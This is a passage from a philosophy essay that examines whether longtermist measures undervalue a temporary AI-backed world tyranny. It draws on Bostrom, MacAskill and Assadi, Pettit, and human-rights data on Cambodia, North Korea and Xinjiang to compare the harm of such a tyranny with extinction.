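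One of Curran's replies is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. Protecting one city from one volcano will probably save nobody, but protecting many cities from many disasters probably will. She admits that this has difficulties. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems clearly worthwhile, yet a complaint discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Limited aggregation would help here, because it would allow complaints that strong to be added together. Another difficulty is that a government could attach a useless project to a worthwhile programme and justify the two together.

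She also points out that the chances are low for different reasons. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and over a long enough period one will. We often do not know whether our efforts to affect the far future would work at all.

Work against tyranny could fall on either side of this distinction. Coups happen fairly often, so a programme to protect many countries against them would probably save someone from living under a dictatorship. A permanent takeover of the whole world could happen only once, and nobody has tested a safeguard against one.

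Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar problem about ordinary duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other individual, as could a voter or a protester. They argue that in at least some of these cases the person clearly ought to act, and that the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall. In a footnote, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

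Heikkinen does not think this refutes limited aggregation. On the most plausible versions, small benefits count unless they compete with something much more serious. You may have good reason to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. He adds that people who accept full aggregation also struggle to explain why one person's vote matters when it makes no difference to the result.

He concedes that we cannot always put identified people ahead of statistical ones, because we would then have to sacrifice any number of unknown people to save one known person. To avoid this, he follows Frick in treating the strongest individual complaint as only part of what makes an act right or wrong. That seems right, but it means that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the strongest complaint. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against non-aggregative and partly aggregative views,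 because accommodating them would mean giving up much of the work longtermists care about. Curran suspects that no moral theory can keep both our reluctance to add up small complaints and our sense that we may protect people from unlikely catastrophes.

### What is best and what one ought to do

Strong longtermism comes in two forms, axiological and deontic, and objections about complaints apply mainly to the deontic form. Greaves and MacAskill define the axiological form as a claim about how good our options are. In the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The deontic form is the claim that we ought to choose such options in those decisions.

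They define "the far future" as everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now. If the thousand-year tyranny began today, about nine-tenths of it would fall after that date, so most of the benefit of preventing it would count as long-term. They also stress that the axiological claim is only comparative.

A contractualist can accept the axiological form and reject the deontic one. Saving the larger number might be best, and we might still owe it to the person with the gravest complaint to save them instead. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

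1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies, and the option asks comparatively little of the person choosing, they ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best.

The argument is compatible with rights, since Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture might always be wrong, however much good it would do. In a footnote, they say that strong longtermism could not justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, partly because constraints against such serious wrongs may be absolute or nearly so, and partly because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. The next section tests that answer on a temporary tyranny that would lower the risk of extinction.

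A funder choosing between work on extinction and work on tyranny breaks no side constraint either way, so rights give no reason to reject the argument in that case. Heikkinen's objection is more relevant. He points out that the premise about high stakes seems plausible because we think of cases like lying to a murderer to save ten people, each of whom has a great deal to lose. But the stakes can also be high because a vast number of people each have very little to lose, as when leaving one person to die would prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe.

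Preventing extinction might have the same structure. Heikkinen suggests that being brought into existence, if it benefits people at all, benefits them less than escaping extreme poverty. If it also benefits them much less than escaping a life of terror, the people whom extinction would prevent from existing have weaker claims than the tyranny's victims, however many of them there could be. This is plausible if we think people who never exist miss nothing. Someone who thinks a happy life benefits the person who gets it as much as a ruined life harms its victim will reject the comparison, and can then add up the missing lives even under limited aggregation.

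Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, challenges the same step from what is best to what we ought to do, but appeals to the non-identity problem. Charlotte Unruh objects more broadly in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. She denies that we have any general duty to bring about the best outcome, even when doing so would require little sacrifice. On her view, the duty to help others requires us to help often enough, but leaves us free to choose whom to help and how. We can fulfil it by helping people now or in the far future, among other ways.

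In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh argues that we have special responsibilities to future people because we bring them into existence, which makes them unlike strangers in a distant galaxy.

In his post *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, the philosopher Richard Chappell replies that this gives people too much freedom. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He thinks it would be indecent not to press it because saving the person would do nothing for music, the cause they support. Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and allows that some people might think it permissible to press that one instead. But if the rescue button would prevent a genocide, he thinks we clearly have to press it.

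He also argues that good people want to know which choice moral reasons best support, not just how little they can get away with. Even if preventing extinction is not a duty, they might have most reason to do it. This is a fair reply to someone who uses Unruh's view to excuse indifference, but critics of aggregation can dispute it too, because they doubt that vast numbers of small benefits provide such strong reasons.

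On Unruh's view, a funder need not put preventing extinction first, but need not give the tyranny's victims priority either. A foundation that ignored both disasters and gave generously to hospitals could satisfy the duty she describes. Chappell's genocide case is awkward for this view because most people think preventing an atrocity on that scale, when they can do so without sacrificing anything, is not just one good project among many.

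### Domination by a kind ruler

Longtermists tend to reason about how much good we can do, while political philosophers pay more attention to values such as justice and legitimacy. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that the two fields have had almost no explicit contact. As a result, longtermists have said little about whether a regime can wrong its subjects without making their lives go badly.

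Suppose the AI-backed regime closes its prisons. Its subjects are rich, healthy and as happy as they would have been in a free society, so a year under the regime is worth as much as a year in a free society. The share measure then shows no loss, and neither does a total of the absolute harm to people's welfare.

On Philip Pettit's account of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997), these people are still unfree. He gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone else's unchecked power to interfere in your choices. Unlike a free person, the slave cannot look others in the eye without needing to flatter or fear them.

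An AI-backed ruler would be much closer to this kind of master than earlier dictators were, because the regime would not depend on people who could refuse its orders. 80,000 Hours warns that people with no say in the decisions that shape their lives would have no protection if their rulers made extremely harmful choices, but Pettit's objection applies even if the rulers never make such choices.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued against Pettit that the likelihood of the master interfering can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. If there is no real chance that he will interfere, they say, his power does not make the slave any less free. On their view, a welfare total that included the risk of future cruelty might miss very little.

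AI could make this disagreement matter in practice. The founder could train the systems that run the state never to harm a subject, then destroy everyone's ability to retrain them, including the founder's own. The chance of cruelty would then be close to zero, so Carter and Kramer would have much less to object to. Pettit's answer is less clear. The founder would have given up power, but the systems would still decide what people may do, and nobody could challenge or replace them. Domination on Pettit's account requires an agent with power over others, so the systems would dominate everyone if they are agents. If they are only machinery, it is hard to say who would be dominating the subjects.

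Another objection is that Pettit's standard may be impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always band together and overpower the rest, even in a democracy. If so, the free history also contains domination, and we would need to say how much worse it is to live under one ruler whom nobody can remove. That comparison seems possible, since an AI-backed ruler doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas citizens who want to oppress their neighbours have to persuade many others to join them.

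Longtermists can answer Pettit by counting freedom as part of what makes a future valuable. They could then assign a lower value to every year under a dictatorship, even one with happy subjects. This would also give them a better reason to fear a mild regime that never ends, because they would no longer need to assume that a comfortable future has almost none of the value of the best ones. But the objection to the fraction would remain, because a thousand years of domination would still be a tiny share of a long future.

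Counting the total number of people who live under domination has a different weakness, because it ignores what the rulers do with their power. If humanity has a million years left, a kind dictatorship that lasts throughout dominates more than 900 times as many people as the thousand-year tyranny, so the count alone ranks the kind dictatorship as far worse.

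## Whether the measure would permit a temporary tyranny for the sake of safety

Suppose the founders of the thousand-year regime argue that anyone with a small laboratory will soon be able to make a virus that kills everybody, and that they must seize power because only a government that watches everyone can prevent it. If they are right, their rule would lower the risk of extinction but ruin 108 billion lives. An official who considers only the share of the future at stake might agree to it.

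### What Maxipok recommends

Bostrom's rule of thumb for such choices, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A thousand years of tyranny followed by full recovery is an OK outcome. Someone who applied the rule literally would accept the tyranny in return for any reduction in existential risk, however small, because the rule ignores differences between OK outcomes.

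Bostrom does not want people to apply Maxipok literally. He writes that it is "not a principle of absolute validity" and recommends it only for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He presents it as an aid to setting priorities, which is different from advising a government on whom to imprison.

Two other remarks in the same 2013 paper seem more permissive. Bostrom writes that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth it if humanity then realized its potential slightly more efficiently in the long run. He also writes that getting the setup right matters more than avoiding a "brief" delay before humanity puts the universe's resources to good use, and that even several million years is brief in this context.

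Both remarks concern how an advanced civilization uses its resources, and neither mentions oppression. The remark about delay is fairly harmless, since people can live well while distant galaxies go unused. The remark about a dip in welfare is harder to dismiss, because tyranny takes welfare away from people, and Bostrom sets no limit on how deep the dip may be or who has to live through it.

### The case for watching everyone

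*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) comes much closer to the founders' argument. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it is far better governed than it is now. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it, and nobody can put it back. One of his examples is a world in which people could build nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which comes to over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

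He concludes that general protection would need policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI systems would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers could send police or a drone to anyone who looked suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output. Under the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would be enough governance, even if it were not legitimate.

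Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such powers, and says he passes over most of the objections because they are well known, not because they are weak. He warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this creates a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way. Requiring several independent parties to approve its use might reduce that risk. But he adds that even if the project made totalitarianism more likely overall, the added risk "might be worth accepting" for the protection it brought.

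In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and points to the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, the founders' case fails without any need to weigh lives against probabilities.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance does not depend on the share measure. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, as devastation, so someone who cared only about people now alive could also favour surveillance. The size of the future does affect how much oppression the protection could justify.

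### The price of a thousand years

Count each life under the tyranny as a whole life's value lost, so that the regime costs about 10¹¹ lives. If it lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, and N future lives are at stake, a pure expected-value total favours the regime when

Δp × N > 10¹¹, or Δp > 10¹¹ / N.

The break-even point is a reduction of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) if we count the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom thinks possible on Earth alone, and 10⁻⁴¹ if we count his 10⁵² lives run on computers.

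The right-hand side of the inequality is the fraction of humanity's future that the tyranny destroys. For anyone who maximizes expected value, this fraction is also the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify the regime. A longtermist who says that the tyranny destroys only a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future therefore implies that an equally small cut in extinction risk would justify it, unless they accept some further principle that rules out the trade.

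Officials would more likely face a policy that raises the risk of tyranny than one that makes it certain. Building the surveillance system, for example, might raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny by ten percentage points. The expected loss would be 10¹⁰ lives, which a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would offset on the Earth-only total.

Nearly all of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million on average. That is fewer than one person saved for every thousand who would live under the regime.

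### A permanent government and a temporary one

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that longtermists should give up Maxipok because some actions that reduce existential risk make the future worse. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money available. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If we treat a catastrophe as worth nothing, the gain from x is

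(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

They call the first term the action's existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the change in how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens.

In the paper's Strong World Government example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, lowering the value of civilization by 5% "at all future times". If the future without the government is worth 100, its existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so it does more harm than good. Maxipok still recommends it. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

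The same formula gives a very different answer for the thousand-year tyranny. Suppose this tyranny also cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, and life under it is worth nothing.

| Regime | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, makes life 5% worse | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Lasts 1,000 years, makes life worthless, in a million-year future | +1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
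| Lasts 1,000 years, makes life worthless, in Bostrom's Earth-only future | +1 | −0.0008 | +0.9992 |

The calculation rules out a government that makes life slightly worse forever but permits one that ruins the lives of everyone it rules, provided that it ends. Making the temporary regime crueler hardly affects the result. To reverse it in the Earth-only future, each year under the regime would have to destroy as much value as 1,250 good years contain. A regime that made life worthless could also rule 8 billion people for 1.25 million years, ruining 125 trillion lives, before the harm equaled the benefit.

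MacAskill and Assadi do not defend such a regime. Their example shows, as they intend, that Maxipok overlooks permanent losses too small to count as catastrophes. But their correction helps only people whose losses last. Both terms of the formula measure value over the whole future, so a loss that ends early still counts for almost nothing.

MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok also doesn't help the victims of a temporary tyranny. Bostrom may have been right to focus on existential risk if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy. They reject it, partly because a dictator with permanent power could make the future anything from terrible to wonderful, and partly because groups with different values might divide up space. That puts many possible futures in the middle of the range. But a future with a thousand terrible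 years followed by a billion good ones would still be near the top.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges" rather than existential risks alone. They define these as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Preventing a thousand-year tyranny that was otherwise certain would just meet this standard if humanity had a million years ahead of it. It would fall short by a factor of 125 on Bostrom's Earth-only total.

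### Whether the regime would really end

A longtermist can reply that nobody could know in advance that the tyranny would last only a thousand years. Bostrom warns that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow. He also writes that coordination strong enough to monitor the world's population would create "very significant existential risks" of its own, including permanent repression. MacAskill and Assadi add that a dictator with only temporary power at first might keep it just long enough to get AI capable of making it permanent.

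The risk that a temporary tyranny becomes permanent can easily outweigh the safety it provides. If the regime cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a 2% chance of never ending and leaving the future worthless, it does more harm than good. Even Maxipok would reject it, since a permanent regime of that kind is an existential catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on how likely lock-in is. Some people think that the effects of everything short of extinction, including global dictatorships, eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism, and they reject it because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If the skeptics were right, every tyranny would be temporary, and almost any of them would be acceptable by this measure if it lowered the risk of extinction.

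So the danger of permanence gives a longtermist a good reason to oppose the founders, but the reason concerns the people who would live after the thousandth year. It would disappear if the founders could guarantee that the regime would end. If AI systems can enforce a constitution indefinitely, they can presumably also enforce a clause that dissolves the state on a fixed date. A reliable clause would remove the protection that this objection gives the people living under the regime, without improving their lives.

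### Whether the founders would be right

People who want power have a reason to exaggerate the dangers that only they can prevent. Bostrom writes that people could exploit speculation about risk to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and limits on the civil liberties that keep societies "free and sane", and that this could easily increase existential risk overall.

Sincere founders could also be wrong about whether the tyranny would make humanity safer. Bostrom points out that when an analysis puts a disaster's probability extremely low, the chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw may be much higher than that probability. He uses this to argue that risks may be larger than they look, but it applies equally to claims about safety. Someone who calculates that worldwide surveillance would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 has little reason to be confident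 that it would not raise the risk instead.

Bias can defeat an expected-value argument for seizing power, but uncertainty alone cannot, because an uncertain benefit can still be positive on average. Suppose a hundred groups sincerely believe that seizing power would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If ten are right and the other 90 would raise the risk by half a point, the average takeover raises it by 0.35 points. A longtermist should then support a firm rule against all such takeovers, including the ten that would have worked, because no group can tell whether it is one of the ten.

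This is the best argument I can find within longtermism for refusing the founders, but it depends on how takeovers affect the risk of extinction. If 60 of the hundred groups were right, the average takeover would lower the risk by 0.4 points, and the same reasoning would favour letting them try. The 108 billion victims would barely affect the decision either way.

### Refusing for the victims' sake

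A side constraint against tyranny protects people because of what a tyranny's founders would do to them, even if the regime would end on time and achieve its purpose. Greaves and MacAskill answered, about the guillotine, that such constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do similar good.

The claim about alternatives is plausible here. Bostrom suggests closer tracking of dangerous biological materials, background checks for laboratory staff, disease monitoring and better air filtration. Suppose these measures would remove 99% of a 1% risk of extinction. The tyranny would also remove the rest, reducing the risk by a further one in 10,000. That is ten times the break-even figure for 10¹⁶ lives, so someone who insisted on the very best outcome would still choose the tyranny. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, requires only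 an option close to the best, and these measures would qualify. Refusing the tyranny is therefore permissible, but so is choosing it unless a constraint forbids it.

A constraint that is only "nearly" absolute can give way when enough is at stake. If the stakes include lives that have not begun, preventing extinction is the goal most likely to override it. But if only people who would otherwise die count, a one-point cut in extinction risk seems to save far too few to justify oppressing 108 billion. A longtermist who wants the constraint to protect the victims therefore has to say which lives can override it.

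Constraints also apply more clearly to the founders than to those who make their rule possible. An engineer who designs the surveillance system, or a legislator who votes to build it and keep it in reserve, imprisons nobody, but both make it more likely that someone else will. A constraint cannot forbid all such risks, because almost every policy carries some risk that others will abuse it. People therefore have to decide how large a risk is acceptable, and if they use the share measure to decide, quite a large risk of temporary tyranny could seem minor.

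### Refusing to act on tiny probabilities

The 10⁻⁴¹ threshold is absurd, and many longtermists would say so. No evidence could show that a policy changes the risk of extinction by so little. Bostrom notes that very small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value. One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a trillion. This would block the trade at 10⁻⁴¹, but not at one in 100,000 or in the world-government example, where the reduction is 1%.

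Another response is to put an upper limit on how valuable the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi explain that with such a limit, no outcome can justify a large certain loss if the outcome is improbable enough. But the limit would have to be very low to protect the tyranny's victims. If the regime cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the limit would have to be below the value of 10¹³ lives. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people at a time. If each lived for 80 years, that society would reach 10¹³ lives in 8,000 years, and no life after that could add any value.

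MacAskill and Assadi also argue that badness has no lower limit, since a hell with ten times as many people in it seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has an upper limit, the suffering of victims whose lives are worse than nothing would keep its full weight while the value of the happy future levelled off. But even a minuscule chance of a hell spread across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. They conclude that, on this view, promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

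Neither response is really about the victims. A funder who followed a rule against acting on tiny probabilities would also ignore a project with a tiny chance of preventing the tyranny.

### The moral excuse

Torres fears that political leaders will not consider any of these replies. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres asks whether any means would be off-limits if the end were a utopia of 10⁵⁸ people. Torres also cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who worried about what might happen if politicians took seriously Bostrom's comparison between tiny risk reductions and billions of lives. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed constraints on what people may do for the far future, but objects that Bostrom wants to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

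Häggström has complained that Torres's citations of his work misleadingly suggest that he, too, opposes longtermism. Häggström's position shows that a person can accept longtermism and still worry about how a government might use it. Torres has been less willing to find common ground, and in *A Harmful Idea* dismissed a defence of longtermism by a researcher at Bostrom's institute as getting "almost everything wrong".

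Two replies to Torres are fair, but neither answers the worry about a temporary tyranny, where the excuse of preventing extinction might be valid by the measure's own standard. The first is that a false excuse does not discredit the principle it misuses. Tyrants have claimed to act for national security, equality and God, and a ruler who lied about preventing extinction would be abusing longtermism in the same way. The second is that permanent tyranny is one of the disasters longtermists most want to prevent.

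Longtermism also gives a tyrant an unusually easy excuse. A ruler who claimed to be protecting people now alive would have to point to a danger large enough to justify what the regime was doing to them, but one who appealed to 10¹⁶ future lives would need to claim only a one-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of extinction, which nobody could check. Every year without a plague would look like evidence that the surveillance was working, so the regime could keep using the excuse indefinitely.

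## Measuring tyranny by the harm to the people who live under it

A measure of absolute harm counts only what a regime does to the people who live under it, not the future lives that a ruler might use as an excuse. The regime kills, tortures and imprisons some of them, frightens many more, watches all of them and denies them a say in government. Calculating this requires finding out how many people suffer each harm and deciding how bad each one is.

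### What real regimes have done

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but even death tolls can be uncertain. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline, 2015) found that earlier estimates of the death toll ranged from 741,000 to 3.315 million. The highest estimate came from a later Cambodian government, which added up reports of deaths without checking whether several people had reported the same one.

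Heuveline worked from population figures instead:

excess deaths = population before − population after + births − expected deaths + net immigration.

Nobody knows any of these numbers exactly, so he ran the calculation with many plausible combinations. The median result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the population at risk, and 95% of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million.

The "expected deaths" are those that would have happened if the Khmer Rouge had never taken power. Subtracting them avoids blaming the regime for people who would have died anyway. Counting only executions would miss the people the regime killed by starving them, working them to exhaustion and cutting off their medicine. Heuveline doesn't expect agreement on when a regime's responsibility begins and ends, since some Cambodians died from the civil war that preceded the regime and others from the famine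 it left behind. He counts only deaths that occurred while the Khmer Rouge held power.

Demographers working for the tribunal that tried the regime's leaders reached a similar total. The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results* reports their estimate that 1.75 to 2.2 million out of about 8 million people died, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them violently. 80,000 Hours writes that the Khmer Rouge "murdered about one-quarter" of Cambodians. That fraction is about right for all excess deaths but too high for violent deaths, which were between 10% and 16% of the population. The distinction matters for a criminal charge, but a measure of harm should include the people who starved.

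Heuveline also estimates how many fewer babies were born because of the regime, and keeps that figure separate from the deaths. A measure of harm to the people who live under a tyranny has to separate them too, because otherwise it would count people who were never born.

North Korea refused entry to the UN's commission of inquiry, which made its prisoners harder to count. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) relied instead on public testimony from more than 80 witnesses and experts and on over 240 confidential interviews. It estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, roughly 0.4% of a population of about 25 million, and that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died in such camps over five decades from starvation, forced labour, torture and execution.

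The commission found that the government's decisions had caused at least hundreds of thousands of deaths from hunger outside the camps. The government knew food was running short well before it first appealed for international aid in 1995. It punished people for travelling or trading to find food, kept aid workers out of some of the worst-affected areas and continued to prioritize weapons.

Most North Koreans never go to a camp, so counts of deaths and prisoners leave out what the regime does to them. The authorities decide where people live and work. Citizens need permission to leave their province, and they can earn rewards for informing on one another. The camps also harm people who are never sent to one, because the police do not tell families where relatives arrested for political crimes are held. The commission concluded that the police do this deliberately to spread fear.

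The UN human rights office's 2025 update, *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who had left the country. It reports that people must attend weekly self-criticism sessions, and that elections have turnout above 99% and often a single candidate. By the end of the 2010s, the government controlled people's lives more completely than it had in decades, partly because of surveillance technology.

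Before the pandemic, people the police caught with foreign films could often bribe their way out of punishment. Better surveillance and a more determined government have made that harder, and escapees reported more executions from 2020 onwards for distributing such material. Corruption had given people some protection, which an AI system that monitored every phone and took no bribes would remove.

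In the same interviews, however, former detainees also described cameras in detention facilities, regular inspections, new complaint procedures and a slight fall in violence by guards. Complaining was still dangerous, and food and medical care were no better. But the cameras suggest that surveillance can restrain guards as well as prisoners if the people in charge want it to.

Xinjiang, a region in western China, shows how surveillance can lead to mass detention. Police there appear to have used a computer platform that combined many kinds of personal data and flagged people for investigation. Between 2017 and 2019, the authorities detained a substantial proportion of the region's Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The total number is unknown, but some researchers estimate that it included 10–20% of minority adults in certain counties. In one leaked list, the reasons for detention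 included having too many children, wearing a veil and applying for a passport. Of 26 former detainees who spoke to UN staff, two-thirds reported torture or other ill-treatment. The Chinese government describes the detention centres as vocational schools, denies mistreating anyone and says that they have closed.

Even with this technology, the authorities needed many people. By the government's account, about 1.1 million officials regularly visited 1.6 million local residents under one programme, and many stayed in families' homes for days at a time. Rulers who could leave this work to AI would not need to recruit those officials or worry about them sympathizing with their hosts.

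### Cruelty and comfort under AI-backed rule

North Korea's rulers have always had reasons to fear losing power, but a ruler with a secure AI workforce might have none. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers whether this would make life better or worse for everyone else.

She gives two reasons to expect cruelty. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and some might actively want to cause harm. Rulers who began with good intentions would also have little reason to keep them, since they would face no consequences for ignoring other people's interests whenever those interests became inconvenient. In a democracy, a small group of extremists usually can't commit mass atrocities because much of the population has to support the government's general direction.

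On the other hand, a secure ruler would have less need for repression, and AI might create enough wealth for most people to live better than the richest do today. Some rulers might have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. Hadshar considers these arguments plausible but not particularly compelling, and points out that spite and fanaticism could outlast the practical reasons for repression.

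Past regimes can't settle whether a secure ruler would harm people less, because no government so far has been secure enough to test it. In North Korea, tighter control has come with more executions, which counts against the hopeful view, but the government still treats foreign films and even the wrong vocabulary as threats. The famine there is more worrying evidence, because a government can let people starve without hating or fearing them if it cares more about something else. Great wealth would make feeding everyone cheap, but rulers who needed no workers would lose one of their reasons to do it.

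A measure of absolute harm depends heavily on what kind of rulers people get. Let d again be the fraction of a good year's value that a year under the regime destroys. The thousand-year case destroys the equivalent of 8 × 10¹⁰ good life-years if the rulers are mild and d is 0.01, and a hundred times as much if they make life worthless and d is 1. Both losses would round to zero as shares of a future of 10¹⁸ life-years.

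### Severity in human-rights practice

Human-rights practitioners already rank harms without reference to the future's total value. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, and Shift's *About This Interactive Version* describes them as the global standard for companies. Under the principles, a harm's severity depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people suffer it) and whether anyone can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

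The thousand-year tyranny is severe on every criterion. It ruins the lives of 108 billion people, and the 92 billion who are born and die under it will never receive any remedy.

Under the principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, but they may not ignore the rest. A company can therefore rank a harm low without implying that it is trivial. Someone who ranks disasters by the fraction of humanity's future potential they destroy could adopt the same attitude, though using this measure does not in itself encourage people to do so.

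The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses similar criteria, namely scale, scope, probability and reversibility. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and a more detailed model for applying it a year later. The Council of Europe (2026) intends them for companies as well as governments, but neither is legally binding.

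Because HUDERIA covers democracy as well as rights, assessors have a reason to report that an AI system could help a small group escape control by elections and courts, even if nobody would be injured. HUDERIA also keeps probability separate from scale and scope, which helps a tyranny's possible victims because an assessor can record that a worldwide tyranny is unlikely and still record that it would be terrible.

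Neither set of criteria includes a way to weigh different harms against each other, so an official couldn't use them to decide whether it is worse to torture a thousand people or to put a million under constant surveillance. This omission is sensible in guidance for companies, which mostly need to know where to start. But anyone comparing a tyranny with extinction must still work out how to weigh such harms, which is the hardest part of the comparison.

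### Harm thresholds in American AI law

American state laws on advanced AI define harm more narrowly. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of their most powerful models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

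New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments aligned its definition with California's.

Loss of self-government does not count under either law. Suppose a president used loyal AI systems to cancel elections, censor every message and confine opponents to their homes. If the takeover killed or seriously injured nobody and damaged no property, it would not reach the threshold, however long it lasted. A bloody coup might not qualify either, because AI soldiers obeying a human commander would have human oversight. California's definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and this exception would cover more actions if the president controlled the courts.

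Legislators wrote these thresholds to decide what developers must disclose, so leaving tyranny out doesn't imply that they think it harmless. But a company that built its safety work around the legal definition could examine every risk on the list without asking whether its models might help someone take over a country.

### A comparison in life-years

Health economists compare very different illnesses by using disability-adjusted life-years. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people live with an illness, weighted from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. The same method can be adapted to tyranny:

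harm = years lost by people the regime kills + d × years lived under the regime.

In Cambodia, deaths account for most of the harm. If each of the 1.9 million dead lost 40 years, they lost 76 million life-years in total. About 8 million people lived under the regime for 3.7 years, which adds only about 30 million life-years even if those years were worthless.

When a regime lasts longer, the harm it does to daily life can exceed the harm from the deaths it causes. Suppose North Korea's camps and famine killed a million people, who lost 40 years each, or 4 × 10⁷ life-years. Over five decades, a population of 25 million lives 1.25 × 10⁹ life-years. The harm to the living is therefore greater than the harm to the dead if the regime makes an average year of life more than about 3% worse. This comparison counts the daily fear of speaking among 25 million people, though it may seem to slight the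 dead.

A smaller tyranny, with ten years of AI-backed rule over 50 million people, amounts to 5 × 10⁸ life-years lived under it. The thousand-year case amounts to 8 × 10¹², or 16,000 times as many. Painless extinction takes about 40 years from each of the 8 billion people then alive, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years in total. For simplicity, the table leaves out the years lost by people the two regimes kill.

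| Event | Harm if a year under the regime is 10% as bad as a year lost | Harm if it is 50% as bad | Largest share of an Earth-only future lost, if life under the regime is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year regime over 50 million people | 5 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Painless extinction | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Thousand-year world tyranny | 8 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

If we count only people who actually live, the thousand-year tyranny is worse than extinction in both harm columns. Extinction is worse if we instead measure the share of humanity's future potential lost.

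The break-even point is 3.2 × 10¹¹ / 8 × 10¹², or 4%. In general, a world tyranny that lasts T years does more harm than extinction, on this count, when

d > 40 / T.

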